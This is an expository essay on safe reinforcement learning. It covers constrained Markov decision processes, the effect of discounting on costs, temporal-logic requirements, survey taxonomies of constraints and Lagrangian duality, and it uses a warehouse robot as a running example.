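# Safe reinforcement learning with constrained Markov decision processes, and what discounted costs cannot express

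## Costs, discounting and temporal properties

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of it. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements that the agent has to meet along the way. These requirements are usually written using a second number, the cost, which measures harm, and a limit on how much cost may build up. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, credit this framework to Eitan Altman's 1999 work and describe it as the field's prevalent formalism in recent years. A limit on accumulated cost suits some safety requirements well and others badly.

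### The model

A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a set of actions and, for each state and action, the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent reached that state. For a robot that carries parcels across a warehouse, the state might be its position and battery charge, and the actions might be to roll one square in some direction or to stay put. Because wheels slip, an attempt to roll north might succeed with probability 0.95 and otherwise leave the robot where it was.

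A policy is the rule the robot uses to pick its actions. A stationary policy gives the probability of each action from the present state alone, while a history-dependent policy may use all the states and actions so far. Following a policy in the MDP generates a run, an endless sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …. Because the robot can slip and the policy may be random, one policy can produce many runs, some more probable than others.

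At each step the robot receives a reward r(s, a), say 1 for a delivered parcel, and a nonnegative cost c(s, a). The cost can be a graded quantity, such as the amount of dust drawn into the motors, or a binary indicator. In OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a suite of simulated robot tasks, the cost is by default 1 on any step where the robot does something unsafe, such as knocking a fragile vase, and 0 otherwise.

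### What a discount factor does

The sum of costs over an endless run can be infinite. The standard remedy is to discount later costs, which gives c₀ + γ_c·c₁ + γ_c²·c₂ + …, where cₜ is the cost at step t and the discount factor γ_c is between 0 and 1. Rewards have their own discount factor, γ, though most papers use the same value for both.

With γ_c = 0.99, a harm 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same harm now, and a harm 1,000 steps away for about 0.00004. If the warehouse robot acts ten times a second, 1,000 steps take less than two minutes. Raising γ_c to 0.999 makes the weight decay about ten times more slowly, but the decay is still exponential. The expected discounted sum also equals the expected undiscounted sum in a process that stops with probability 1 − γ_c after every step. At γ_c = 0.99, such a process lasts 100 steps on average.

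Costs that represent harm are discounted partly to keep their sum finite. If each step costs at most C, the discounted total is at most C/(1 − γ_c), which is 100 times C when γ_c is 0.99. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) gives this reason, adds that discounting simplifies both the theory and the numerical algorithms, and notes that people and animals appear to prefer immediate rewards. That preference is a weak reason to discount harm, since a robot that falls into a pit next week will be just as broken as one that falls in today.

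Discounting is mathematically convenient, however. Write V(s) for the expected discounted sum that a policy collects from state s onwards. V satisfies the Bellman equation, which sets the value of a state equal to the immediate amount plus γ times the average value of the next state. One can solve it by starting from any guess for V, using the right-hand side to compute a better guess, and repeating. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, a property that *Dynamic Policy Programming* (2010) calls a contraction. *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that the equation therefore has exactly one solution, by Banach's fixed-point theorem. At γ = 0.99, a hundred passes are guaranteed to reduce the error to 37 per cent of its starting size, while at γ = 0.999 the same guarantee takes a thousand. A designer who raises γ to give distant harm more weight therefore also slows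 convergence.

Learning from samples involves a similar trade-off. Problems with large discount factors are generally harder to solve, but policies trained with small ones can perform very poorly over the long run, according to work reviewed in *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021). Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, showed that for several standard learning methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a term to the training loss that restrains the learned values, which helps when data are scarce. *How to Discount Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2015) reports that raising the factor gradually during training can improve the result. In practice, then, people choose the discount factor partly to help the algorithm learn, which has nothing to do with when harm matters.

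### The constrained problem

A constrained MDP (CMDP) puts the two signals together. The task is to find a policy π that solves

maximise E_π[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E_π[ Σ (γ_c)ᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d,

where the sums run over all steps t = 0, 1, 2, … and E_π is the average over the runs that π generates. The number d is the budget. There may be several costs, each with a budget of its own, and the policies that keep within all of them form the feasible set. *CSPO* (2026), a recent paper on training algorithms, still starts from this statement, with a single γ throughout. For small MDPs with known probabilities, linear programming solves the problem exactly.

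A budget on discounted cost does not cap the total number of unsafe steps. Suppose the cost is 1 on an unsafe step and 0 otherwise, with γ_c = 0.99 and d = 5. A robot that behaves unsafely on 5 per cent of its steps forever has an expected discounted cost of 0.05 / (1 − 0.99) = 5, which is within budget. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei), which introduced Safety Gym, instead uses undiscounted costs summed over finite episodes in its experiments, so d is the average number of unsafe steps allowed per episode.

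Giving harm its own discount factor can also make the problem harder to solve. Csaba Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), cites a theorem by Eugene Feinberg on problems with m states and 2m − 1 constraints, each with a different discount factor. Even deciding whether any policy meets all the constraints is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast as the problem grows.

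### Why not a penalty in the reward?

A designer could drop the separate cost signal and train the robot on r − λc, where λ is a fixed penalty per unit of cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a collision penalty of −100: the agent may still choose to collide if it expects more than 100 in reward elsewhere. The designer can raise the penalty, but Ray and colleagues argue that nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to the desired safety level. If the penalty is too small, the agent learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too severe, the agent may learn nothing.

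Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, make the same criticism of deep learning in general. In a task that required half of a neural network's weights to be zero, finding an acceptable coefficient by bisection took seven full training runs. A limit instead sets the wanted level directly, in its own units. It also makes a weakened requirement easier to notice, because loosening a limit visibly changes the requirement, whereas lowering a coefficient can pass for routine tuning.

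A deeper problem is that sometimes no penalty singles out the right policy. Suppose that once per run the robot chooses between a dusty shortcut, with reward 1 and cost 1, and a clean detour, with reward 0 and cost 0. With a budget of 0.3, the best policy takes the shortcut with probability 0.3. If a penalty λ replaces the budget, the robot always takes the shortcut when λ is below 1 and never takes it when λ is above 1. At exactly λ = 1 the two routes are worth the same, so every policy is equally good, including always taking the shortcut, which exceeds the budget more than threefold. Szepesvári makes this point with a two-state example and concludes that folding the constraint into the reward fails even when one knows the ideal penalty. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) states more broadly that goals in a class that includes constrained MDPs cannot, in general, be written as one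 fixed reward function of state and action.

With neural networks, the right answer to a constrained problem may not minimise the penalised objective for any penalty weight, even as one of several tied solutions. Ramirez and colleagues give a simple example: minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ ε, for x between 0 and π/2 and ε strictly between 0 and 1. The answer is x = arcsin ε, but the minimum of cos x + λ sin x always lies at one end of the interval, whatever the weight λ. They accept that a penalty may be the better tool when the quantity is a soft preference.

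The CMDP formula defines which policies are acceptable, but Ray and colleagues concede that the framework does not by itself show how to stay within the limits while exploring. They therefore claim too much when they also argue that constraints resolve a fixed penalty's failure to account for safety during training. In response to the objection that somebody still has to write the cost function, and may write it wrongly, they argue that a cost can be learned from human judgements just as a reward can. They add that a rule against striking people carries over from one task to the next in a way that a reward for assembling widgets does not.

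Ray and colleagues call the range of constraints that well-designed cost functions can express "quite vast". They derive this from the reward hypothesis, the idea that reward functions can describe all goals and purposes. This is odd support, since constrained MDPs are themselves a case where a single reward function is not enough. Whether their optimism is justified depends on what one wants to require of a run.

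### Requirements about whole runs

Dust is a matter of more or less. Many other requirements are not: the robot has either fallen into the pit or it has not. A temporal property is a statement that is true or false of a whole run, and the usual language for such statements is linear temporal logic (LTL), which Amir Pnueli introduced in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. Its raw material is a set of simple propositions, such as "pit" for "the robot is in the pit", each of them true or false at every step. Formulas combine these with ¬ (not), ∧ (and), ∨ (or) and → (if … then), and with four operators that refer to time:

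- X φ ("next"): φ holds at the next step.
- G φ ("always"): φ holds now and at every later step.
- F φ ("eventually"): φ holds now or at some later step.
- φ U ψ ("until"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

X (next) and U (until) are the only temporal operators LTL needs, since the others can be defined from them. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines F φ (eventually φ) as "true U φ", and G φ (always φ) as ¬F ¬φ, which means that φ never fails. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, use F and G to express some classic control tasks. Keeping a pole balanced on a cart is G up, and driving an underpowered car to the top of a hill is F goal.

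The warehouse robot has five requirements to meet.

| Requirement | In LTL | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Keep total exposure to dust low | No direct formula for a total; "at most one dusty step" is G(dust → X G ¬dust) | Safety, if the limit is a number of steps |
| Never enter the pit | G ¬pit | Safety |
| After an alarm, stay still until the reset | G(alarm → ((still U reset) ∨ G still)) | Safety |
| Eventually deliver | F delivered | Reachability |
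| Visit the charger again and again | G F charger | Recurrence |

The dust requirement is awkward to express in LTL because LTL has no operator for addition. Allowing at most two dusty steps takes one extra level of nesting in the formula, and allowing at most fifty takes forty-nine. LTL cannot express a limit on the average over many runs, because a formula is true or false of a single run. A cost signal is clearly better suited to this requirement.

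The alarm rule ends with "∨ G still" because the operator U requires that the reset eventually happen. Without this ending, a robot that stood still forever because nobody pressed the button would break the rule.

The classes in the last column differ in what a finite part of a run can establish. A safety property, in this technical sense, is one whose every violation can be detected after finitely many steps. If the property is that a robot never enters a pit, the violation occurs when it first enters, and nothing it does afterwards can undo it. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* calls the part of the run up to that moment a bad prefix. For a reachability property, such as a parcel eventually arriving, success can be detected at a definite step, but failure never can, since the parcel might still arrive later. No finite part of a run can settle whether a recurrence property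 holds, because a robot that has visited the charger a thousand times may never go back, and one that has never been there may start visiting it repeatedly.

The technical sense of "safety" is narrower than the everyday one. A robot that blocks a fire exit because its battery is flat is a hazard, but the charger requirement that would prevent this is not a safety property. Yang and colleagues, following Zohar Manna and Pnueli, list further classes of property. These include persistence (F G φ), where φ holds forever from some point on, and finitary properties, such as "φ holds for two steps", which can always be checked in a fixed number of steps.

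A policy generates many runs, so a temporal property must be paired with a probability to become a requirement on the policy. The policy can be required to satisfy the property almost surely, meaning with probability one. A chance constraint instead requires the probability of a violation to be at most some small δ. A third option is to maximize the probability of satisfying the property, which is how Yang and colleagues define an LTL objective.

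Some researchers use both languages in one system. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, takes its safety rules from LTL and formulates its learning problem as a discounted CMDP with a cost budget. Such a cost constraint may fail to capture the intended property in three ways. It limits an expectation, whereas the pit rule applies to each run. It discounts future costs, whereas the charger rule covers steps arbitrarily far in the future. Finally, the cost depends only on the current state and action. *Do It for HER* (2026) observes that tasks written in temporal logic naturally lead to rewards that depend on the past, which classical reinforcement learning methods cannot handle directly, and the same is true of costs. A robot rolling down an aisle may be in the same state and take the same action whether or not an alarm sounded ten steps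 earlier, and c(s, a) is then the same in both cases.

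## How the surveys classify safety constraints

Temporal logic classifies requirements by what a finite part of a run can establish. Surveys of safe reinforcement learning use other criteria, and the earliest classified algorithms more than requirements.

### From kinds of risk to kinds of constraint

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, separated methods that change what the agent optimises from methods that change how it explores, for instance by letting a teacher step in with advice. They then split the first group by four criteria:

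- The worst-case criterion selects the policy whose worst run is best.
- The risk-sensitive criterion combines the average return (the discounted sum of rewards) and a measure of risk, such as the variance, in one formula.
- The constrained criterion maximises the average return subject to limits.
- A residual category holds measures from finance, such as value at risk.

An example that García and Fernández take from Matthias Heger shows how much the average and worst-case criteria can differ. One policy has an average return of 311 + 2γ and another 310 + 2γ, so an agent that maximises the average prefers the first. But the first policy can return as little as 44 + 2γ, while the second always returns at least 310 + 2γ. García and Fernández still consider the worst-case criterion too restrictive in general, because it gives full weight to events so rare that they may never happen.

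The constrained criterion was then a small part of the field. Its constraints mostly limited the return itself, such as by setting a minimum for its average or a maximum for its variance, rather than a separate cost. García and Fernández criticized the criterion on three grounds: the right threshold is hard to choose, the constraints do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term, and limits on the return or its variance describe danger poorly in most risky domains. A separate cost signal largely resolves the third problem, but the first two also apply to constrained MDPs.

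Their scheme also separates closely related criteria. It classes a penalty on the probability of reaching an error state as risk-sensitive, whereas Kushwaha and colleagues list a limit on nearly the same quantity as a type of constraint. The category depends on where that quantity appears in the optimisation problem, and readers can infer little from it about what the designer requires of a run.

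*Policy Learning with Constraints in Model-free Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Halev and Liu, 2021) groups algorithms first by type of constraint, then by method. Cumulative constraints limit a discounted sum of costs, an average cost per step, or the probability that a run's total cost exceeds some threshold. Instantaneous constraints must hold at every step. They are explicit if a formula can check whether an action complies, as with storage capacity, and implicit if the agent has to learn from data which actions comply, as with network delays.

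Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) organise *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* around five questions: how to find a safe policy, how much data this takes, and what applications, benchmarks and open challenges exist. They divide the methods by whether the algorithm uses a model of the transition probabilities. One of the definitions of safety they collect is that an agent is safe if it never reaches an unsafe state. They then formulate the problem as a discounted constrained MDP, which limits the expected discounted cost and so permits some visits to unsafe states whenever the budget is above zero. They observe that most methods for constrained MDPs use cumulative cost, which they consider natural for tasks such as motion planning and resource allocation.

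In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao and colleagues (2023) argue that many critical real-world constraints are state-wise rather than cumulative or probabilistic. For example, a car must not collide, and a robot may release a glass only when the glass is on a stable surface. They sort methods by when safety holds. Some methods aim for a safe policy once training has converged, while others keep every intermediate policy safe. The second group requires either enough prior knowledge to define a set of safe policies in advance, or a safe initial policy from which the agent explores cautiously. Both of these approaches restrict exploration.

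Zhao and colleagues stress that the collision constraint depends only on the current state, not on the trajectory that led there. The warehouse robot's alarm rule is therefore not state-wise in their sense.

Two newer surveys cover more tools and settings. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) covers functions from control theory that certify that a system remains stable or stays inside a safe region. Kushwaha and colleagues extend the constrained MDP to several agents, whose constraints can be coupled. They also list five alternatives to the expected cumulative cost: limits at every step, limits on the probability of failure, risk measures, a multi-objective view and temporal logic. The multi-objective view describes the trade-off between reward and cost, on which a budget picks out one point.

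### Seven formulations

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) gives the most precise classification. It covers only the constrained criterion and distinguishes seven versions of it. In each version the agent maximises the expected discounted reward, and only the constraint differs. Runs end at a fixed step H, and costs lie between 0 and 1. In the table below, U is the set of unsafe states, 1(…) equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, and the sums run from t = 0 to H. All the examples concern the warehouse robot.

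| Formulation | Formula | Plain meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total | E_π[Σ (γ_c)ᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ d | The discounted cost of a run, averaged over runs, stays within the budget | Dust drawn into the motors |
| Expected time in unsafe states | E_π[Σ (γ_c)ᵗ 1(sₜ ∈ U)] ≤ d | The discounted number of unsafe steps, averaged over runs, stays within the budget | Steps spent in the forklift lane |
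| Chance constraint | P_π[sₜ ∈ U for some t ≤ H] ≤ δ | At most a fraction δ of runs ever enter an unsafe state | A fall into the pit on at most one shift in 1,000 |
| Expected per-step limit | E_π[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ dₜ for every t | At each step, the cost averaged over runs stays under that step's limit | Average noise, with a lower limit at night |
| Total on every run | P_π[Σ (γ_c)ᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d] = 1 | Almost surely, the discounted cost of the run stays within the budget | Energy drawn from the battery in a shift |
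| Fixed per-step limit on every run | P_π[c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d] = 1 for every t | Almost surely, no step costs more than d | Motor torque |
| Changing per-step limit on every run | P_π[c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ dₜ] = 1 for every t | Almost surely, no step costs more than that step's limit | A speed limit that drops during staff hours |

Wachi and colleagues mainly distinguish constraints on averages from constraints that must hold almost surely. Almost-sure constraints usually give more safety and less reward. They group chance constraints with the averages, which is defensible because the probability of failure is the expectation of a quantity that is 1 on runs that fail and 0 on the others. A chance constraint limits how often runs fail, but not how badly.

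The survey's table of representative algorithms has 47 entries, of which 23 (49 per cent, by a count of the rows) use the expected total. Another four limit the expected time in unsafe states, which is a special case of the expected total, and including them raises the share to 57 per cent. The next most common constraint is a fixed per-step limit on every run, with eight entries. The table is a selection of algorithms, so these shares are only a rough guide to the field.

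The same table shows what each algorithm guarantees. Eighteen of the 23 algorithms for the expected total learn by interacting with their environment. Twelve of those 18 have no theoretical safety guarantee, and only one has a guarantee that covers training. Seven of the eight algorithms for a fixed per-step limit have a guarantee that covers training. The expected total is thus the most popular formulation but has among the weakest guarantees, although algorithms for per-step limits often need stronger assumptions, such as prior knowledge of the environment.

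### When one constraint can replace another

Wachi and colleagues compare formulations by the policies they permit. Formulation A *transforms* into formulation B if every constraint of form A has a counterpart of form B that permits the same policies. B is a *conservative approximation* of A if the counterpart permits only policies that the original constraint also permits. This definition does not limit how many of the original's policies the counterpart may exclude. For example, requiring zero expected unsafe steps is a conservative approximation of every chance constraint, even one that allows failure on half of all runs.

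Wachi and colleagues state three theorems:

1. The expected total and the expected time in unsafe states both transform into the expected per-step limit.
2. The expected per-step limit, without discounting, is a conservative approximation of the chance constraint.
3. The total on every run and the fixed per-step limit on every run both transform into the changing per-step limit on every run.

Some of these claims follow directly from the definitions. Expected time in unsafe states is an expected total cost, with a cost of 1 in U and 0 elsewhere, and a fixed limit is a special case of a changing limit. The remaining claims are harder to check, and not all of them are true.

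**From a chance to a sum.** Chance constraints are hard to handle directly, because whether a run has failed depends on all of its steps together. The usual way out is Boole's inequality, by which the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. Applied to the events "the robot is in U at step t", it gives

P_π[sₜ ∈ U for some t] ≤ Σ P_π[sₜ ∈ U] = E_π[number of steps in U].

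If the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, the probability of failure is also at most δ. Masahiro Ono and colleagues used this bound in 2015 to plan for robots in space exploration. The second theorem largely follows their result.

The bound is safe but can be very strict. Suppose the robot enters a hazard zone on 1 per cent of its runs and stays there for 50 steps. The chance of a violation is 0.01, while the expected number of unsafe steps is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. This policy satisfies a chance constraint with δ = 0.01 but violates a limit of 0.01 on expected unsafe steps. To meet that limit with stays of the same length, the robot could enter the zone on only one run in 5,000. Raising the limit to 0.5 would allow the policy, but it would also allow one that enters the zone for a single step on half of its runs.

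The two sides of the inequality differ by a factor equal to the average number of unsafe steps in runs that have at least one. If the cost is incurred only once per run, when the robot enters a state it cannot recover from, the factor is 1 and the bound is exact. This is why Kushwaha and colleagues can describe an expected cost as "essentially" the probability of failure. The bound also requires γ_c = 1, because discounting reduces the sum but not the probability.

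The second theorem is stated for per-step limits, but its proof establishes only a limit on the sum over steps. Choosing limits dₜ in advance that add up to δ closes this gap. For δ = 0.01 and 1,000 steps, an equal split allows a probability of 0.00001 at each step. Fixing the limits in advance makes the approximation even stricter, because the robot cannot offset a higher risk at a doorway with a lower risk in empty aisles.

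**From a sum to per-step limits.** The first and third theorems rest on bookkeeping. Let η₀ = d, and after each step subtract the cost and divide by γ_c:

ηₜ₊₁ = (ηₜ − c(sₜ, aₜ)) / γ_c.

The number ηₜ is the remaining budget, expressed in costs at step t. Dividing by γ_c makes the remainder grow, because later costs count for less. Since costs are never negative, a run stays within its budget exactly when no step costs more than what remains. With a budget of 3, no discounting and a cost of 1 at every step, the remainder at the first four steps is 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the fourth step exceeds the budget.

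Wachi and colleagues move from single runs to averages by taking expectations on both sides. They correctly state that the expected total cost is at most d if and only if E_π[c(sₜ, aₜ)] ≤ E_π[ηₜ] at every step. They then set the per-step limit dₜ to E_π[ηₜ] and conclude that the constraint on expected total cost is a special case of the constraint on expected cost at each step.

But this limit depends on π, while the expected per-step formulation uses limits that the designer sets beforehand. Suppose the robot crosses two aisles in turn, and in each can take a dusty lane with cost 1 or a clean lane with cost 0. With a budget of 1 and no discounting, it may take the dusty lane in either aisle but not in both. Fixed limits that permit each of these choices must allow a cost of 1 in each aisle, so they also permit two dusty lanes, with a total cost of 2. A different cost function would not help,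 because each per-step limit applies to only one aisle, while the budget applies to their total. The expected total therefore does not transform into fixed per-step limits under the survey's definition.

The proof provides a way to audit a given policy by comparing its average cost at each step with the average remaining budget. It does not provide limits that an algorithm could enforce at one step without knowing how the policy uses the budget at earlier steps.

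The third theorem has a similar gap because ηₜ varies from run to run. The robot can close this gap by including ηₜ in its state, as the algorithm Sauté RL does, because within a single run ηₜ depends only on costs already incurred. It cannot do the same for an average budget, since it cannot observe an average over all runs during one of them. Wachi and colleagues consider algorithms for per-step constraints promising in the long run because they see such constraints as easier to handle than cumulative ones. Their argument holds for budgets that every run must keep, once the state includes the remaining budget, but it gives little reason to expect the same benefit for average budgets.

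### Requirements outside the seven

Wachi and colleagues deal with numerical constraints. Their framework leaves out temporal logic, limits on the variance of the return, rules in natural language, and the requirement that an agent can always get back to its safe starting state. However, they call logic useful for bringing human knowledge into learning, and they mention shielding, in which a monitor blocks actions that would break a rule.

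Some temporal properties can still be expressed in the seven formulations. A cost of 1 in the pit, with a fixed limit of 0 at every step of every run, expresses "never enter the pit" up to step H. The alarm rule can be expressed only if the state includes a record of the alarm. The charger rule, a recurrence property, cannot be expressed because all seven formulas stop at step H. The paper states that its key ideas extend to endless runs but does not work out the extension.

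Gu and colleagues list formal methods as a family of techniques for finding a safe policy, alongside Lyapunov functions and Gaussian processes. They thus treat logic as a tool rather than a type of requirement. Kushwaha and colleagues treat logical formulas as a type of requirement, such as avoiding a region unless some event happens. They convert the formula into an automaton, a finite set of memory states, and add the automaton's state to the state of the MDP, so that costs can depend on the past. They concede that this is not a traditional constraint for a constrained MDP, and the rest of their survey largely assumes expected cumulative costs. They do not address whether a limit on an average, discounted cost is faithful to the original formula, even with this memory.

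Risk measures are also missing from the seven. The most common in this literature is conditional value at risk, the average cost over the worst α per cent of runs. If the robot draws in no dust on 99 per cent of its runs and 100 grams on the remaining 1 per cent, its average is 1 gram, but its conditional value at risk at the 1 per cent level is 100 grams. Kushwaha and colleagues note that such constraints often do not fit the linear structure of constrained MDPs and call for specialised algorithms.

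Gan and Mandal (2026), in *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, propose a formulation that none of the surveys contains. They criticise the usual constraint, and the surveys that centre on it, because the constraint limits expected cost only as measured from the start of a run. Low costs early in a run can therefore offset high costs later, and harmless runs can offset harmful ones. They instead require the expected discounted cost from then on to stay under a limit set for the current state, after every history the policy can produce.

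This changes which policies are best. In an example from Gan and Mandal, a run starts in one of two states with equal probability, and both lead to a third state, where the only action with any reward has reward 1 and cost 1. The limit on future cost is 0 in one of the starting states and 1 everywhere else. A stationary policy behaves the same in the third state after either start, so it must never take the action, and its reward is 0. A policy with memory can take the action only after the start with limit 1, for an expected reward of γ/2. Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal stationary policy is NP-hard. For policies with memory, they give a polynomial-time algorithm that comes close to the best reward and exceeds each limit by at most a small tolerance.

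Their constraint avoids averaging over the start of the run, but it doesn't account for harm already done, so a robot that has just taken in a lot of dust gets the same allowance as a clean one in the same state. It also keeps the discount factor, so a limit of 5 in every state still allows a robot to behave unsafely with probability 0.05 at every step forever.

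## An average budget for harm

A constrained MDP accurately expresses only the first of the warehouse robot's five requirements, low total exposure to dust. Even then, the designer must want to limit average exposure and to count later dust for less. The theory for such requirements is nearly complete. Small problems with known transition probabilities can be solved exactly, and several algorithms have proven bounds on how much reward and safety are lost while learning those probabilities.

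### Counting visits instead of choosing actions

The theory begins by changing the unknown. Instead of searching for a policy directly, one searches for how often the policy takes each action in each state. The occupancy measure of a policy π is

x(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P_π(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the sum runs over all steps t. It is the discounted frequency of the pair (s, a), and the factor 1 − γ makes the frequencies add up to 1. If every run stopped with probability 1 − γ after each step, x(s, a) would be the probability that the robot is in state s and takes action a on its last step.

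If rewards and costs share one discount factor, the expected discounted reward is Σ x(s, a) r(s, a) / (1 − γ), and the expected discounted cost is the same expression with c in place of r. Both are linear in x but not in the policy, because changing the action in one state also changes how often the robot reaches other states.

Not every table of frequencies is possible, since the robot has to arrive in a state before it can act there. If μ(s) is the probability of starting in s, an occupancy measure satisfies

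Σₐ x(s, a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ x(s′, a′) P(s | s′, a′)

for every state s, where the last sum runs over all pairs (s′, a′). The left side is the frequency of being in s, and the right side adds up starts in s and arrivals from elsewhere. Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, shows that these flow equations, together with x ≥ 0, describe the occupancy measures exactly. The constrained problem therefore becomes a linear program:

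maximise Σ x(s, a) r(s, a)  subject to  Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) ≤ (1 − γ) d, the flow equations, and x ≥ 0.

Kushwaha and colleagues credit this program to Altman's 1999 book, but their version limits Σ x(s, a) c(s, a) to d instead of (1 − γ)d. With γ = 0.9, costs of at most 1 and a budget of d = 4, the correct limit is 0.4. Their limit of 4 would rule out nothing, because the sum can never exceed 1.

A solution x yields a stationary policy that takes action a in state s with probability x(s, a) / Σₐ x(s, a). Memory brings no advantage here. Applying the same formula to the occupancy measure of any policy, including one that uses the past, gives a stationary policy whose occupancy measure satisfies the same flow equations. Those equations have only one solution once the action probabilities are fixed, so both policies have the same occupancy measure, and hence the same expected reward and cost.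 Szepesvári adds a result from Altman's book that, with n constraints, some optimal stationary policy randomises in at most n states.

All of this depends on reward and harm sharing a discount factor. If harm has its own discount factor, γ_c, each policy has two occupancy measures, and one linear program can no longer represent both. *Constrained Markov decision-models with weighted discounted rewards* proves that some optimal policy is then stationary and deterministic only from a certain step onward, and may randomise before it.

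### A budget of four

Suppose there is a single state with two actions. The risky action has reward 1 and cost 1, the safe action has reward 0 and cost 0, the discount factor is 0.9 for both reward and cost, and the cost budget is 4. Always taking the risky action gives a discounted cost of 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10. Taking it with probability p at every step gives an expected discounted cost of 10p and an expected discounted reward of 10p, so the best stationary policy has p = 0.4.

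Other policies also fit the budget, and they behave very differently.

| Policy | Expected discounted cost | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Take the risk with probability 0.4 at every step | 4 | Risk on 40 per cent of steps, forever |
| Toss a coin once; with probability 0.4 always take the risk, otherwise never | 4 | Four runs in ten cost 10, the rest cost 0 |
| Stay safe for nine steps, then always take the risk | 3.87 | Risk on every step from the tenth onward |
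| Take the risk for four steps, then never again | 3.44 | Four risky steps in total |

The first two policies have the same occupancy measure, so no limit on expected discounted cost can allow one and forbid the other, although the second concentrates all the harm in a minority of runs. Of the last two, the policy with infinitely many risky steps has only a slightly higher discounted cost than the one with four, because later steps count for less.

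The best stationary policy in this example has to randomise, and a stationary policy may have to keep doing so forever. A policy that can depend on the past can randomise less. The coin-toss policy, for example, randomises once per run. Feinberg and Shwartz prove in *Constrained discounted dynamic programming* (1996) that, in general, the number of constraints bounds how much randomising an optimal policy needs along any run.

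Some designers will want to avoid randomised policies because, as Szepesvári notes, randomised decisions are hard to explain and account for, in autonomous driving for instance. Yet the best deterministic stationary policy in the example never takes the risk and earns 0 instead of 4. It is also NP-hard to determine whether any deterministic stationary policy meets the constraints. The proof turns a road map with N towns into an MDP, with a reward of 1 for each departure from a chosen town, and requires the discounted total to equal 1 / (1 − γᴺ). A deterministic stationary policy achieves this total only if the traveller returns to the chosen town every N steps, which means passing through every town exactly once per round. Checking the constraints would therefore solve the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether such a tour exists and is known to be NP-hard.

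### The price of harm

Most learning algorithms avoid the linear program and look for a price instead. They use the Lagrangian,

L(π, λ) = (expected discounted reward of π) − λ · (expected discounted cost of π − d),

which charges λ for each unit of cost above the budget and credits λ for each unit below it. Let g(λ) be the largest value of L that any policy reaches at price λ. A policy within the budget never has a Lagrangian below its reward, so g(λ) is at least as large as the best reward obtainable within the budget. The dual problem is to choose λ ≥ 0 so that g(λ) is as small as possible, and the difference that remains is the duality gap.

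In the example, L = 10p − λ(10p − 4) = 10p(1 − λ) + 4λ. When λ < 1, L is largest at p = 1, so g(λ) = 10 − 6λ. When λ > 1, L is largest at p = 0, so g(λ) = 4λ. The two lines meet at λ = 1, where g reaches its minimum of 4. This equals the best reward within the budget, so the duality gap is zero. But at λ = 1, as with the dusty shortcut, every policy gives the same L, including p = 1, whose cost of 10 exceeds the budget of 4.

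The duality gap is also zero for discounted problems with continuous states and actions if rewards and costs are bounded and some policy lies strictly inside every budget (Slater's condition), as Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) prove in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap*. The result is not obvious, because the problem is not convex in the policy. They consider the best obtainable reward as a function of the budget. If one policy is best for a budget of 2 and another for a budget of 6, the average of their occupancy measures is also an occupancy measure, so some policy has the average cost, 4, and the average reward. The curve of best rewards is therefore concave. At any point inside its range, a straight line touches such a curve without passing below it, and the slope of that line is the price λ.

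The argument requires the full set of randomised policies. If only the two deterministic stationary policies were available in the example, the best reward within the budget would be 0 and the smallest g(λ) would still be 4, leaving a gap of 4. The argument also requires a single set of transition probabilities. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives a counterexample in which the constraint must hold for the worst case in a range of transition probabilities. The gap is positive in that example and vanishes when the range shrinks to a point.

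Paternain and colleagues tested their result on a grid with two bridges to a goal, a short unsafe one and a longer safe one, and required the agent to avoid the unsafe bridge with 99 per cent probability. The duality gap effectively vanished when they solved the penalised problem exactly after each change to the penalty weight, but shrank more slowly when they made only one approximate improvement to the policy per change.

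They also claim that algorithms which adjust the multiplier λ during training converge to the optimal solution. Their theorem only bounds how far g(λ) ends up from the best reward, and does not show that the policy in use at the end is any good. The same four researchers made this point two years later in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021). They consider an agent that must spend at least a third of its time in each of two rooms and as much of the rest as possible in the passage between them. Depending on the multipliers, the best response is to stay in one room forever or to spend half the time in the passage. The desired policy is a best response only when both multipliers equal 1, and in that case every other policy is too.

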